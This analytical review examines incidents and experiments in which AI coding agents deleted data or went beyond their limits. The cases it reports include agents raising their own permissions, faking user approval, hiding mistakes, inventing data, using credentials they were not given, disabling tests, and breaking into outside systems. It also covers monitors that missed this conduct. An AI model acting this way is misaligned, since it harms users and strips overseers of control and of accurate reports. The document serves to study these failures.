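In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that readers will misunderstand what the paper means by "incoherence". A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would have an incoherence score close to 1, yet it would almost always achieve its aim. RobertM doesn't see why such a score should reassure anyone that a very capable system won't pursue a harmful goal. A commenter added that the best strategy in some games is to act at random, so an expert player could also look incoherent.

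RobertM also thinks the paper overemphasizes its results on model size, and that the bias in the small trained models came from a lack of ability rather than from having the wrong goal.

The researchers accepted part of this. One agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein, the senior author, said the team had put the blog post together hastily, apologised for it and revised it. He still defends the paper's main claims. He calls the link with task length extremely robust, and he reads the results on model size as showing only that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. He would also rather face a model whose errors are mostly variance, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same over time or across copies.

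RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein disagree most about deception. RobertM says the paper assumes away a system that hides its aims and behaves well during testing. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the system acts on its aims, but tests run before then would find no bias. If it acted in only one run out of 100, the coding formula would count 99% of the resulting error as variance. The measure doesn't distinguish a rare lapse from a rare deliberate act, so it supports the accident view less than the paper's conclusion suggests.

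### Normal accidents

Hägele and colleagues study the agent by itself, but most of the harm in the database cases also depended on the agent's surroundings, which are the subject of Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. *Accidents, Normal*, his short summary of the theory, gives two conditions that make a system prone to such accidents.

Complex interaction means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators didn't foresee. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow rates nuclear plants high on both. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures combined to melt much of a reactor's core, although operators could easily have handled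 any one of them separately.

A token that reaches both live data and backups meets both conditions. Perrow lists "common-mode connections", where one part serves several others, as a mark of complex systems. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the live database and the same chance of losing the backups. If the two losses are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. If one token can delete both, a single mistake may destroy them together, and the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000, even though the company still appears to have two copies of its data. The coupling is tight when the hosting service deletes data immediately, as it did at PocketOS, and a 48-hour delay loosens it.

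An accident of this kind doesn't require anything to break. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety to AI, points out that many accidents happen when every part works as intended. In the Prisma case, for example, the tool emptied the database at the address it received, as its makers had designed it to.

However, Perrow's theory supports the accident view less than it first appears to. He distinguishes system accidents, in which nobody does anything seriously wrong, from component failures, which are preventable and far more common. He doesn't count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. By that standard, an engineer who stores backups where an ordinary token can delete them has probably set up a component failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that anyone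 who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to show which parts interact and how.

Perrow also thinks that accidents rarely become catastrophes, because many conditions have to coincide. The gas leak at Bhopal killed at least 4,000 people, but hundreds of chemical plants with similar potential had run for decades without such a disaster. The US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as bad, but each time some other condition was missing, such as a dense population nearby. Coding agents may likewise have accidents for years without one coinciding with all the other conditions for a catastrophe. That would be weak evidence that a catastrophe can't happen, since Bhopal's record before 1984 would also have looked reassuring.

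### High-reliability organisations

The main rival to Perrow's theory started from organisations that seemed to contradict it. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and two Berkeley colleagues, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, began studying such organisations in the mid-1980s. They looked at air traffic control, the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and a Californian power company, all of which ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. They attributed this record to habits such as constant attention to small failures, training, and deference to the people who know the equipment best.

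Companies could copy some of this, for example by investigating every near miss by an agent. Other parts transfer badly because the theory relies on experienced front-line workers who sometimes get around a foolish rule to keep the system safe. People are trying to stop coding agents from getting around rules, and an agent starts each session with only the notes it has kept from earlier ones.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that both sides misclassify the systems they discuss. Commercial aviation has few accidents although Perrow calls it complex and tightly coupled, while mining, which he rates much lower, has many. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. They conclude that risk depends on the particular system's design,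 not its industry. For coding agents, this favours the operations view, because a company can keep its backups in an account that no agent's token can access.

A company that can do this may still not bother. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations come to accept a risky practice because nothing has gone wrong yet. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA engineers had seen damaged seals on shuttle flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The paper applies this to AI companies, but the pattern fits users who bypass permission checks at least as well. Its three cases were chosen from famous disasters, so they help explain how the pattern develops but can't be used to estimate how often it ends badly.

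### Whether a catastrophe requires competence

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues almost the opposite of the accident view. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe.

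Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to write a change the engineers would accept, so it would probably cause only minor problems. The danger comes from a superintelligent agent that maximises a flawed score, such as one based on outage counts and simulated test results.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that incompetence alone could cause a catastrophe, but the accident view is about agents that are competent most of the time. The agent at PocketOS found a working token and wrote a valid deletion request, which random behaviour would almost never produce, but it targeted the wrong thing. Marklund and colleagues compare random behaviour with near-perfect pursuit of a flawed goal, so their proof has little bearing on agents in between.

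The two papers agree more about what happens as systems improve. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, that mistake would come to cause most of the model's failures as its other errors shrink. If so, accidents may be the larger danger while agents are skilled but erratic, and flawed goals may become the larger danger later.

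## Were the failures mistakes or deliberate overreach?

The implications of a deleted database for catastrophic risk depend partly on whether the agent recognised the danger before it acted. An agent that didn't see the danger made the kind of mistake the accident view is about, while one that saw it and carried on is closer to the systems that worry writers on loss of control. Controlled experiments suggest that most failures in ordinary use were mistakes. Some agents have also gone past limits they had recognised, but the best evidence of that comes from AI developers' own tests and training runs.

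The word "deliberate" doesn't distinguish between several kinds of behaviour. An error is a harmful step whose danger the agent doesn't recognise. Overeagerness means taking an unrequested step to finish the task, with no sign that the agent considered whether it was allowed. Recklessness means going ahead despite evidence, in the agent's prompt or its own reasoning, that the step may be harmful or forbidden. Concealment means hiding or misreporting what happened, and it can accompany any of the others.

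### Rebuilding an incident without its hazard

Incident reports usually include a claim about what caused the failure. In reports on the Replit deletion, for example, the stated cause is that development work and the live site shared a database. Wang and colleagues test such claims by rebuilding each incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard named in the report, and the other, the matched control, is meant to differ only in lacking it. AI models then do the same task several times in each version. Ordinary code checks the files or database for harm afterwards, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

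For a given model, the hazard's effect is the difference between two probabilities:

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves. A real company whose tests share a database with its live site may be careless in other ways too, so comparing real companies would mix several causes.

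In the Replit rebuild, the system prompt declares a code freeze, and the user reports that the search for executives in a demo application is broken. The project's README mentions that testing and production use the same database. The test suite recreates the table of executives each time it runs, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. The five models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database.

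That average combines models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records, even in 60 further sessions, so its estimated effect is zero and its true rate of wiping them is probably below about 6%. GPT-5.6-sol did no harm in three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three. Most of the deletions therefore probably came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

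The rebuild also suggests that the clearest public case of an agent acting against an order may not have been deliberate. Running a test suite doesn't look like a change to the live system, so an agent could break a freeze this way without deciding to. But Wang and colleagues had to fill in details missing from the reports, and they used current models in place of the original one. They showed that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but not whether it did in July 2025.

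### How often models repeated the mistakes

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models three times each in every condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions. The control wasn't a clean match in seven replications, but in the others the hazard must have caused nearly all the harm.

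Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89% of their 108 replications. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in only 57. The rest came from later reruns, some with older or weaker models and some with extra turns or product details that the reports had omitted, so the 89% doesn't show that current models still make nearly every reported mistake. Twelve replications never reproduced the harm, including cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The researchers think the reports of these cases include too little about what led up to the harmful command.

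Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. This fits the operations view's prediction that failures depend more on the setting than on the model. The support is partial because the replications differ in tasks and instructions as well as in what the agent can access.

Most of these runs used the researchers' own simple harness. The researchers also tested ten of the deletions and other destructive actions in two shipped products, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, with approval prompts switched off. Both products repeated only one of the ten, and did so in all three sessions. In that case, the user's documents were stored in Apple's iCloud and the disk held only empty placeholders, which the agent copied before deleting the originals.

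Neither product did harm in the other nine cases, and in the Replit rebuild both asked for permission because of the freeze. The products probably contributed little to these results, since the same models did about as well in the researchers' harness. With three sessions per case, the tests would usually miss a mistake that happens in one session out of ten.

### Why the agents took the harmful step

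To find out why agents did harm, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions and cut each one off just before the first harmful step. They then had the same model choose its next step five times with the text unchanged, and five times after each of several small edits, such as adding a warning about the hazard or removing the user's request for the step. If an edit sharply reduced the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not, they counted whatever the edit had changed as a cause, and a session could have several causes.

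| Finding | What the test showed | Sessions (of 208) |
|---|---|---|
| The task had asked for the step | Removing the request or the pressure behind it reduced harm | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | A warning reduced harm, whether early or late | 53 |
| The agent needed to hear the rule from the user | Repeating the rule in the user's message reduced harm | 32 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | Harm recurred at least four times in five, and no edit reduced it enough | 42 |
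| Rare slip | Harm recurred fewer than three times in five, and in none of three more tries | 14 |

An edit revealed at least one cause of the failure in 118 sessions. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both. These failures look like mistakes in which the agent did what the task called for without foreseeing the consequences.

The 42 sessions in which the agent acted anyway look more like recklessness, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash account for 37 of them. But the researchers classified a session this way if the model kept choosing the harmful step after they had inserted a warning, which doesn't show that it had noticed the hazard in the original session.

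An edit counted as effective only if it at least halved the harm rate and the 95% confidence intervals before and after didn't overlap. With five tries before and five after, only a drop from five harmful choices to none qualifies. A warning that cut harmful choices from five to one would have failed, so some of the 42 may be sessions in which a warning helped a good deal.

Another experiment reran whole sessions on the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most consistently. Without help, the models did harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. When a note after each tool output gave a fact about the hazard but not its consequence, they did harm in 58% to 82%. When the note also gave the consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. When the user's rule was restated, the models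 did harm in 67% to 80%.

So the agents often had the relevant fact or rule in their prompts but failed to connect it with the command they were about to run. GPT-5.6-sol, acting as a judge, found a similar pattern when it reviewed 164 harmful sessions by two of the models. In 64 of them, a tool output had shown the hazard before the harm, but the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

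### Rare slips and the claim that failures are random

These accidents don't appear to be random. If they were, a model returned to the moment before a harmful step would usually choose differently, but only 14 of the 208 harmful steps were rare slips of this kind. Nine of those 14 came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In longer series of runs, the failure rate varied widely with the situation. GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 30 of 30 sessions with a cleanup script that reached the user's home folder, in 12 of 30 where it could edit a wiki without approval, and in none of 60 that involved sending cryptocurrency in the wrong unit. On the measure from *The Hot Mess of AI*, incoherence is 0 for the cleanup script and 0.6 for the wiki.

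In many cases, a specific setup contains a trap that a given model falls into nearly every time. These results are evidence against the idea that agents wipe databases unpredictably and for no particular reason. Testing can find such a trap, but many agents running the same model could fail in the same way wherever the setup occurs.

But the experiments can't rule out random accidents. Restarting a session just before the harmful step keeps everything that led up to it, so the test doesn't measure randomness in how the agent got there. Three runs per condition will also almost never catch a mistake that happens once in a thousand sessions. The 51 replications that didn't reproduce in the main runs may include some of these mistakes, and the accident view is mainly about rare mistakes by mostly reliable agents.

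### Agents that keep going when they are blocked

The PocketOS deletion began when a credential failed and the agent looked for a workaround. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied similar moments under controlled conditions. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of fault, such as a source folder that the agent couldn't write to. Six of the faults needed outside help. For each run, a rule marked the step at which the tool outputs contained enough evidence to establish the problem.

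On the six faults that needed help, 98.6% of runs reached the point where the agent needed it, yet about a third then used all 80 steps in their budget. In a few runs, the agent went further and tried to guess an administrator's password, read protected credentials or disable the tests it was supposed to pass.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that every such request came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. This timing is less significant than it sounds, because the evidence was complete after about 7.5 steps on average and roughly nine-tenths of the available steps came later. The rule also shows only that the evidence was in the prompt, and a model may not have drawn the conclusion from it.

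Their second experiment is more informative about motive. They gave the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them clearly that an unfinished task was acceptable. The share of runs that used up their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an improper request fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. A system intent on getting past its limits would have little use for such a tool, so much of this behaviour looks like overeagerness, which Chen and colleagues trace to training that rewards finishing. The remedy didn't work for every model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B hardly used the tool.

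### Collections of cases

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). It found both in 25 cases, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

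The cases come from a narrow set of sources. METR took 18 from its own tests, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR excluded tests designed to provoke misbehaviour and believes most of the public cases happened in real use.

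Because METR includes only cases it considers deliberate, the catalogue can't show what share of failures are deliberate. Anthropic's large share of the cases may simply reflect how much the company publishes. Many of the public descriptions give little detail, and a Claude model assigned the finer scores. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

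*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched ordinary users' posts on X for cases of AI scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts between October 2025 and March 2026, each with an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model, told to keep borderline posts, passed 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those out of 9 for evidence of scheming. After the researchers merged duplicates and removed experiments, 698 incidents with scores of 5 or more remained.

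The researchers call these incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes misaligned behaviour even when it is not covert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which can reflect partial evidence, minor behaviour or doubts about the report. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

Some cases suggest that an agent recognised a limit and went past it. Codex noted in its reasoning that it was in read-only mode, then raised its own permissions and wrote a file. In another case, Claude wrote a message approving a deployment, deployed the site, and told the user that the approval had come from them.

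Other cases look like errors. The researchers include the DataTalks.Club deletion, although the agent announced the command and Grigorev let it run. They also include a case where Google's coding agent Antigravity misread a request to clear a cache and deleted a whole drive. Many entries rely on what the agent admitted after its user confronted it, which is weak evidence, like the confessions in the Replit and PocketOS cases.

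Screenshots can also be fake or leave out context. In a check on 52 posts, Claude's scores agreed well with those of two human reviewers, but that agreement doesn't show that the screenshots were real. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or more attention to bad behaviour could explain some of the increase.

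### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

The most thorough investigation of agents' reasons concerns four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three by July 2026 in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in August among transcripts the review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, having Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

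In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the real internet a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: recklessness, and biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

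In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Investigators later showed the model's tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps.

The investigators also reran the model from just before it committed to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, about as often as without those signs.

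The model dropped its original plan every time it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to carry the plan out. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when the reminder came last in the prompt, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since. A model with the goal of harming outsiders would probably have ignored both the statement and the reminder. The drop to 40% also means that an instruction can become less effective while it is still in the prompt, which makes a code freeze declared early in a session even less reliable.

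The other two models that Anthropic examined closely had different failings. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed, partly because the company's name matched the fictional one in the exercise. It attacked much less often when investigators added hints that it wasn't authorised. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.

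Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. However, it was judging its own models and used other models to grade much of the evidence. A model's written reasoning can also leave out what drove its choice. METR has agreed to investigate independently. A model can mislead its overseers unintentionally. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

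All four incidents happened in exercises that asked the model to break into something, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's disclosures and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's published cases are more varied. The company had listed 19 by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

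Two cases from the October batch are among the best evidence of knowing overreach, because the models' doubts were recorded before they acted. One model repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether it was ethical to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it, then downloaded the data. Another questioned whether it had permission, then paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. It later described the money as "effectively abandoned".

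The September batch contains the clearest examples of concealment. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model wrote summaries to carry long tasks forward and included instructions to hide mistakes from the user, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Some of the summaries included instructions to invent missing data without saying so. Another model used an exposed key without authorisation to look up earnings figures for a California county. When that failed, it made up the figures and presented them as real.

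*OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes an unreleased model that inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own summaries, one of which described a persona with "no obligation to be subservient". A model trained on a lot of fiction about rebellious machines can easily produce alarming text like this, so a consistent pattern of actions would be better evidence that the model had an aim of its own.

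OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and favours those that reveal new mechanisms or challenge assumptions about safety, so its reports probably overrepresent unusual behaviour. The company warns that the reports don't show how often misalignment occurs. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The September cases came largely from development and testing rather than customer use.

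The Medicare case is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page records that an OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal during a research task. In Wang and colleagues' rebuild, the agent doesn't have to break in, because its browser holds a saved sign-in to the portal's restricted area. The five models used the sign-in in 14 of 15 incident sessions and entered the area in none of the 30 control sessions.

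If the real agent was in a similar position, it was overeager and did what almost any current model would have done. If it had to get past a refusal, or first questioned whether it had permission, as the model with the wallet did, it was reckless. We can't tell which from the rebuild, because it tests a reconstruction and not the original session.

### Which cases fit which description

| Behaviour | Cases that fit | Main doubt |
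|---|---|---|
| Error | DataTalks.Club, the Prisma shadow database, the iCloud placeholders, possibly Replit | Replit's agent may have recognised that it was breaking the freeze |
| Overeagerness | PocketOS, most of the blocked repair tasks, possibly the Medicare portal | A model may have considered the limit without writing it down |
| Recklessness | Claude Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, the hospital data, the cryptocurrency wallet | Written reasoning may not be the real reason |
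| Concealment | GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries, the invented earnings figures, some of METR's cases | A false report can also be an honest mistake |

PocketOS belongs in two rows of the table. Using a token that nobody had provided for the task was overeager. Deleting production was an error, if the agent's explanation that it mistook production for staging is right. Kiro isn't in the table because Amazon and the Financial Times' sources have disclosed too little about what information the agent had.

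Most of the known cases of recklessness and concealment come from tests and training. In Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 21 of the 27 cases in which an agent left its scope happened in evaluations run by AI developers. One reason is that developers give models very hard or even impossible tasks, often with safeguards off. Another is that they keep the models' reasoning and search it. A small company that loses a database usually has only the commands the agent ran and its apology, so it could easily mistake a reckless act for an error. Deliberate overreach may therefore account for a larger share of failures in ordinary use than the public record suggests.

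Training could produce such behaviour. In the hospital case, the automated grader didn't consistently mark the model's answers as wrong. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's scoring programs had probably rewarded cheating they failed to detect, making the model more likely to cheat again. A model trained this way could learn to go past limits with no aim except a good score.

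In nearly all of these cases, the agent overreached to finish its assigned task. That is some reassurance to anyone who fears that current models have secret plans, but it is less of an answer to Carlsmith's argument that a system may seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Claude Mythos 5, for example, looked for money, accounts and other people's credentials while trying to solve a puzzle.

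## Are the failures becoming rarer as models and safeguards improve?

Newer models make fewer of the recorded mistakes when researchers put them in the same situations, and some safeguards now stop most of the dangerous commands that models still issue. But the total number of failures has probably risen, because many more people use agents and give them riskier work. A company choosing a coding agent cares mostly about the failure rate per session, but the total also matters for the risk of a rare disaster, since every session is another chance for one.

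### Newer models in the same situations

The incidents rebuilt by Wang and colleagues allow the fairest comparison between models, because each model faces the same task and hazard. In 23 of the 108 replications, none of the five current models did harm in the main runs, but an older or weaker model did with no change to the setup. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer of $441,000. Some of these models are small as well as old, so the 23 cases partly reflect model size as well as progress over time.

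In a separate audit, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of incident sessions (95% interval 9% to 18%), compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models on the same replications. It did no harm in five replications where at least four of the other models did, including the one with the iCloud placeholders.

The audit covers only 63 replications, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others and a setup error removed 15. The interval also overlaps the best of the five earlier results. Sonnet 5.5 had built the replications itself, which may have helped it detect the traps.

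Current models ignore planted instructions more reliably than they avoid their own mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in none of 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, but in 26% of sessions with no attacker. Across twelve replications of published prompt-injection exploits against real products, the five models did harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This is progress, but prompt injection caused just 2 of the 72 real-world harms in the catalogue.

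OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the capabilities and safety report published with the model, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in workplace tasks that have ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files or accounts. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. It was 0.0% for every model when the tests added the instructions about asking for confirmation that the models get by default when serving ordinary users. The tasks involved programs such as email and sales software, so the results are weak evidence of what Astra would do with a shell and a production database.

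Another test is closer to the PocketOS case. OpenAI started each run just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned the answers. Most of the situations were low-stakes.

The largest comparison uses 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Sol and Astra each wrote a new final turn for every task, while another model simulated the results of their commands. A monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 actions by Sol, about one in every 740 tasks, and 34 by Astra, about one in every 1,600.

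Some of that drop may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. The monitor judged the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. This is less of a concern for deletions, which OpenAI thinks a monitor could usually recognise from the actions alone. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in misbehaviour between the models was about as large when OpenAI left those tasks out.

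However, flags for searching for credentials increased. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without approval. So Astra seems less likely to work around an explicit refusal, but it still sometimes uses credentials it wasn't given.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on LessWrong, calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination". It also says Sol had been much worse than Anthropic's models at avoiding destructive actions. Part of Astra's improvement may therefore be OpenAI catching up.

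OpenAI's next release shows less change. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. His argument is a reason to trust the scores less, but it isn't evidence that destructive actions have become more common. The two system cards are also less than three months apart.

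Anthropic's results don't show steady improvement either. Anthropic reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 still deleted a developer's 700 GB home folder. The later Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment tests, and Anthropic says it still sometimes takes destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Analysis of its internal activity suggests it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

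### Why the number of incidents has grown

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues contains 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from the first ten months of 2026. That is a rise from about 1.1 a month to 7.7, or roughly sevenfold. Incidents with an attacker rose much less, from 50 to 59. The number of incidents that reach a catalogue depends on three things:

reported incidents = sessions × failures per session × share of failures reported

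Suppose that use grew fourfold between the two periods and the share of failures that became public doubled. If failures per session had stayed the same, public failures would have risen eightfold, so a sevenfold rise would mean that failures per session fell by about a tenth. If use grew fourfold and the share that became public didn't change, the same sevenfold rise would mean that failures per session rose by almost 80%. Nobody has measured use or the share of failures that become public well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

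Agent use has clearly grown. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents who used agents at work almost doubled in the year to April 2026. Each user may also be running more sessions.

Reporting has also changed. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 28 caused no real-world harm. Nearly all of those occurred in AI developers' own tests and became public because the developers chose to disclose them, as OpenAI did with its 19 cases. But these disclosures can't explain the whole rise. Even if all 28 dated from 2026, at least 49 real-world incidents would remain for that year, compared with at most 13 for 2025, which is still a more than fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

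Small changes in which incidents people notice can also alter the trend in a catalogue of this size. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas that found 547 operational safety failures in the public bug reports of AI coding tools alone. If journalists and researchers had reported a few dozen more of those in one year than in another, the trend would look quite different. Web searches in 2026 may also have found recent incidents more easily than old ones.

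The work has also become riskier, since people now use Claude Code more for deploying and operating software. A model could become safer at every task and still do harm in a larger share of its sessions if more of them involve dangerous tasks. The catalogue would then show more failures even as the model's results improved on the fixed tests in a system card.

### Rules, warnings and enforced limits

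One simple safeguard is a rules file, a page of instructions in the repository that the agent loads each session. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested whether such a file keeps agents from crossing a boundary. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here running a DeepSeek model) worked on tasks that each offered a forbidden shortcut. In one set, the agent's own token had expired, but a more powerful one was in a file the task didn't need. The agents ran with a rules file of about 300 words, a neutral file of similar length, or no file, all with permission prompts off.

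For the first two conditions, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and the service, a simple filter with no AI that blocked and recorded any request on a fixed list. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules and 2 of 45 with them, and the gate blocked every one. The runs with the neutral file had no gate, and forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45, though the service itself refused them in three of those.

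These numbers are too small to show whether the rules changed anything. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions without the gate as well, but a mistake in the run script prevented it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the gate than against the file, and the gate works only for boundaries that someone can list in advance.

One smaller result suggests that a specific rule can change an agent's behavior. In all five runs without a file, OpenCode used the token it had found, and with the neutral file it did so in four of five. With a file that forbade using any credential not given for the task, the token never reached the service. But in one of those runs, OpenCode tried an admin token from a backup file on a route that deletes data, and the gate stopped it.

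The rules also made Codex worse at ordinary coding tasks. It passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule was to require a unique key with any request that someone might send twice, and another was to build exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first rule even when the task didn't specify a key. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although most of the hidden tests failed. A team that adds a rule after every accident could easily create conflicting rules like these.

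More explicit instructions greatly reduced malicious actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in OpenAI's Astra card. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Written limits seem to work best when they name the exact action the agent is about to take. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, most of the harm still occurred when the user's rule was restated.

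Warnings about the specific hazard worked better there, especially with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the models still did harm in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the content of the warning made the difference. But a team can only warn about hazards it knows about, and a team that knew its tests wiped the production database would do better to give the tests a separate database. Even with a safe alternative available, the models did harm in at least 67% of sessions unless the task told them to use it.

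Wang and colleagues also tested safeguards taken from incident reports and vendors' fixes. The table shows the combined results for their five models. The last column covers variants that the researchers designed to get around the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in variants designed to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
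| Checks on tools, such as limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
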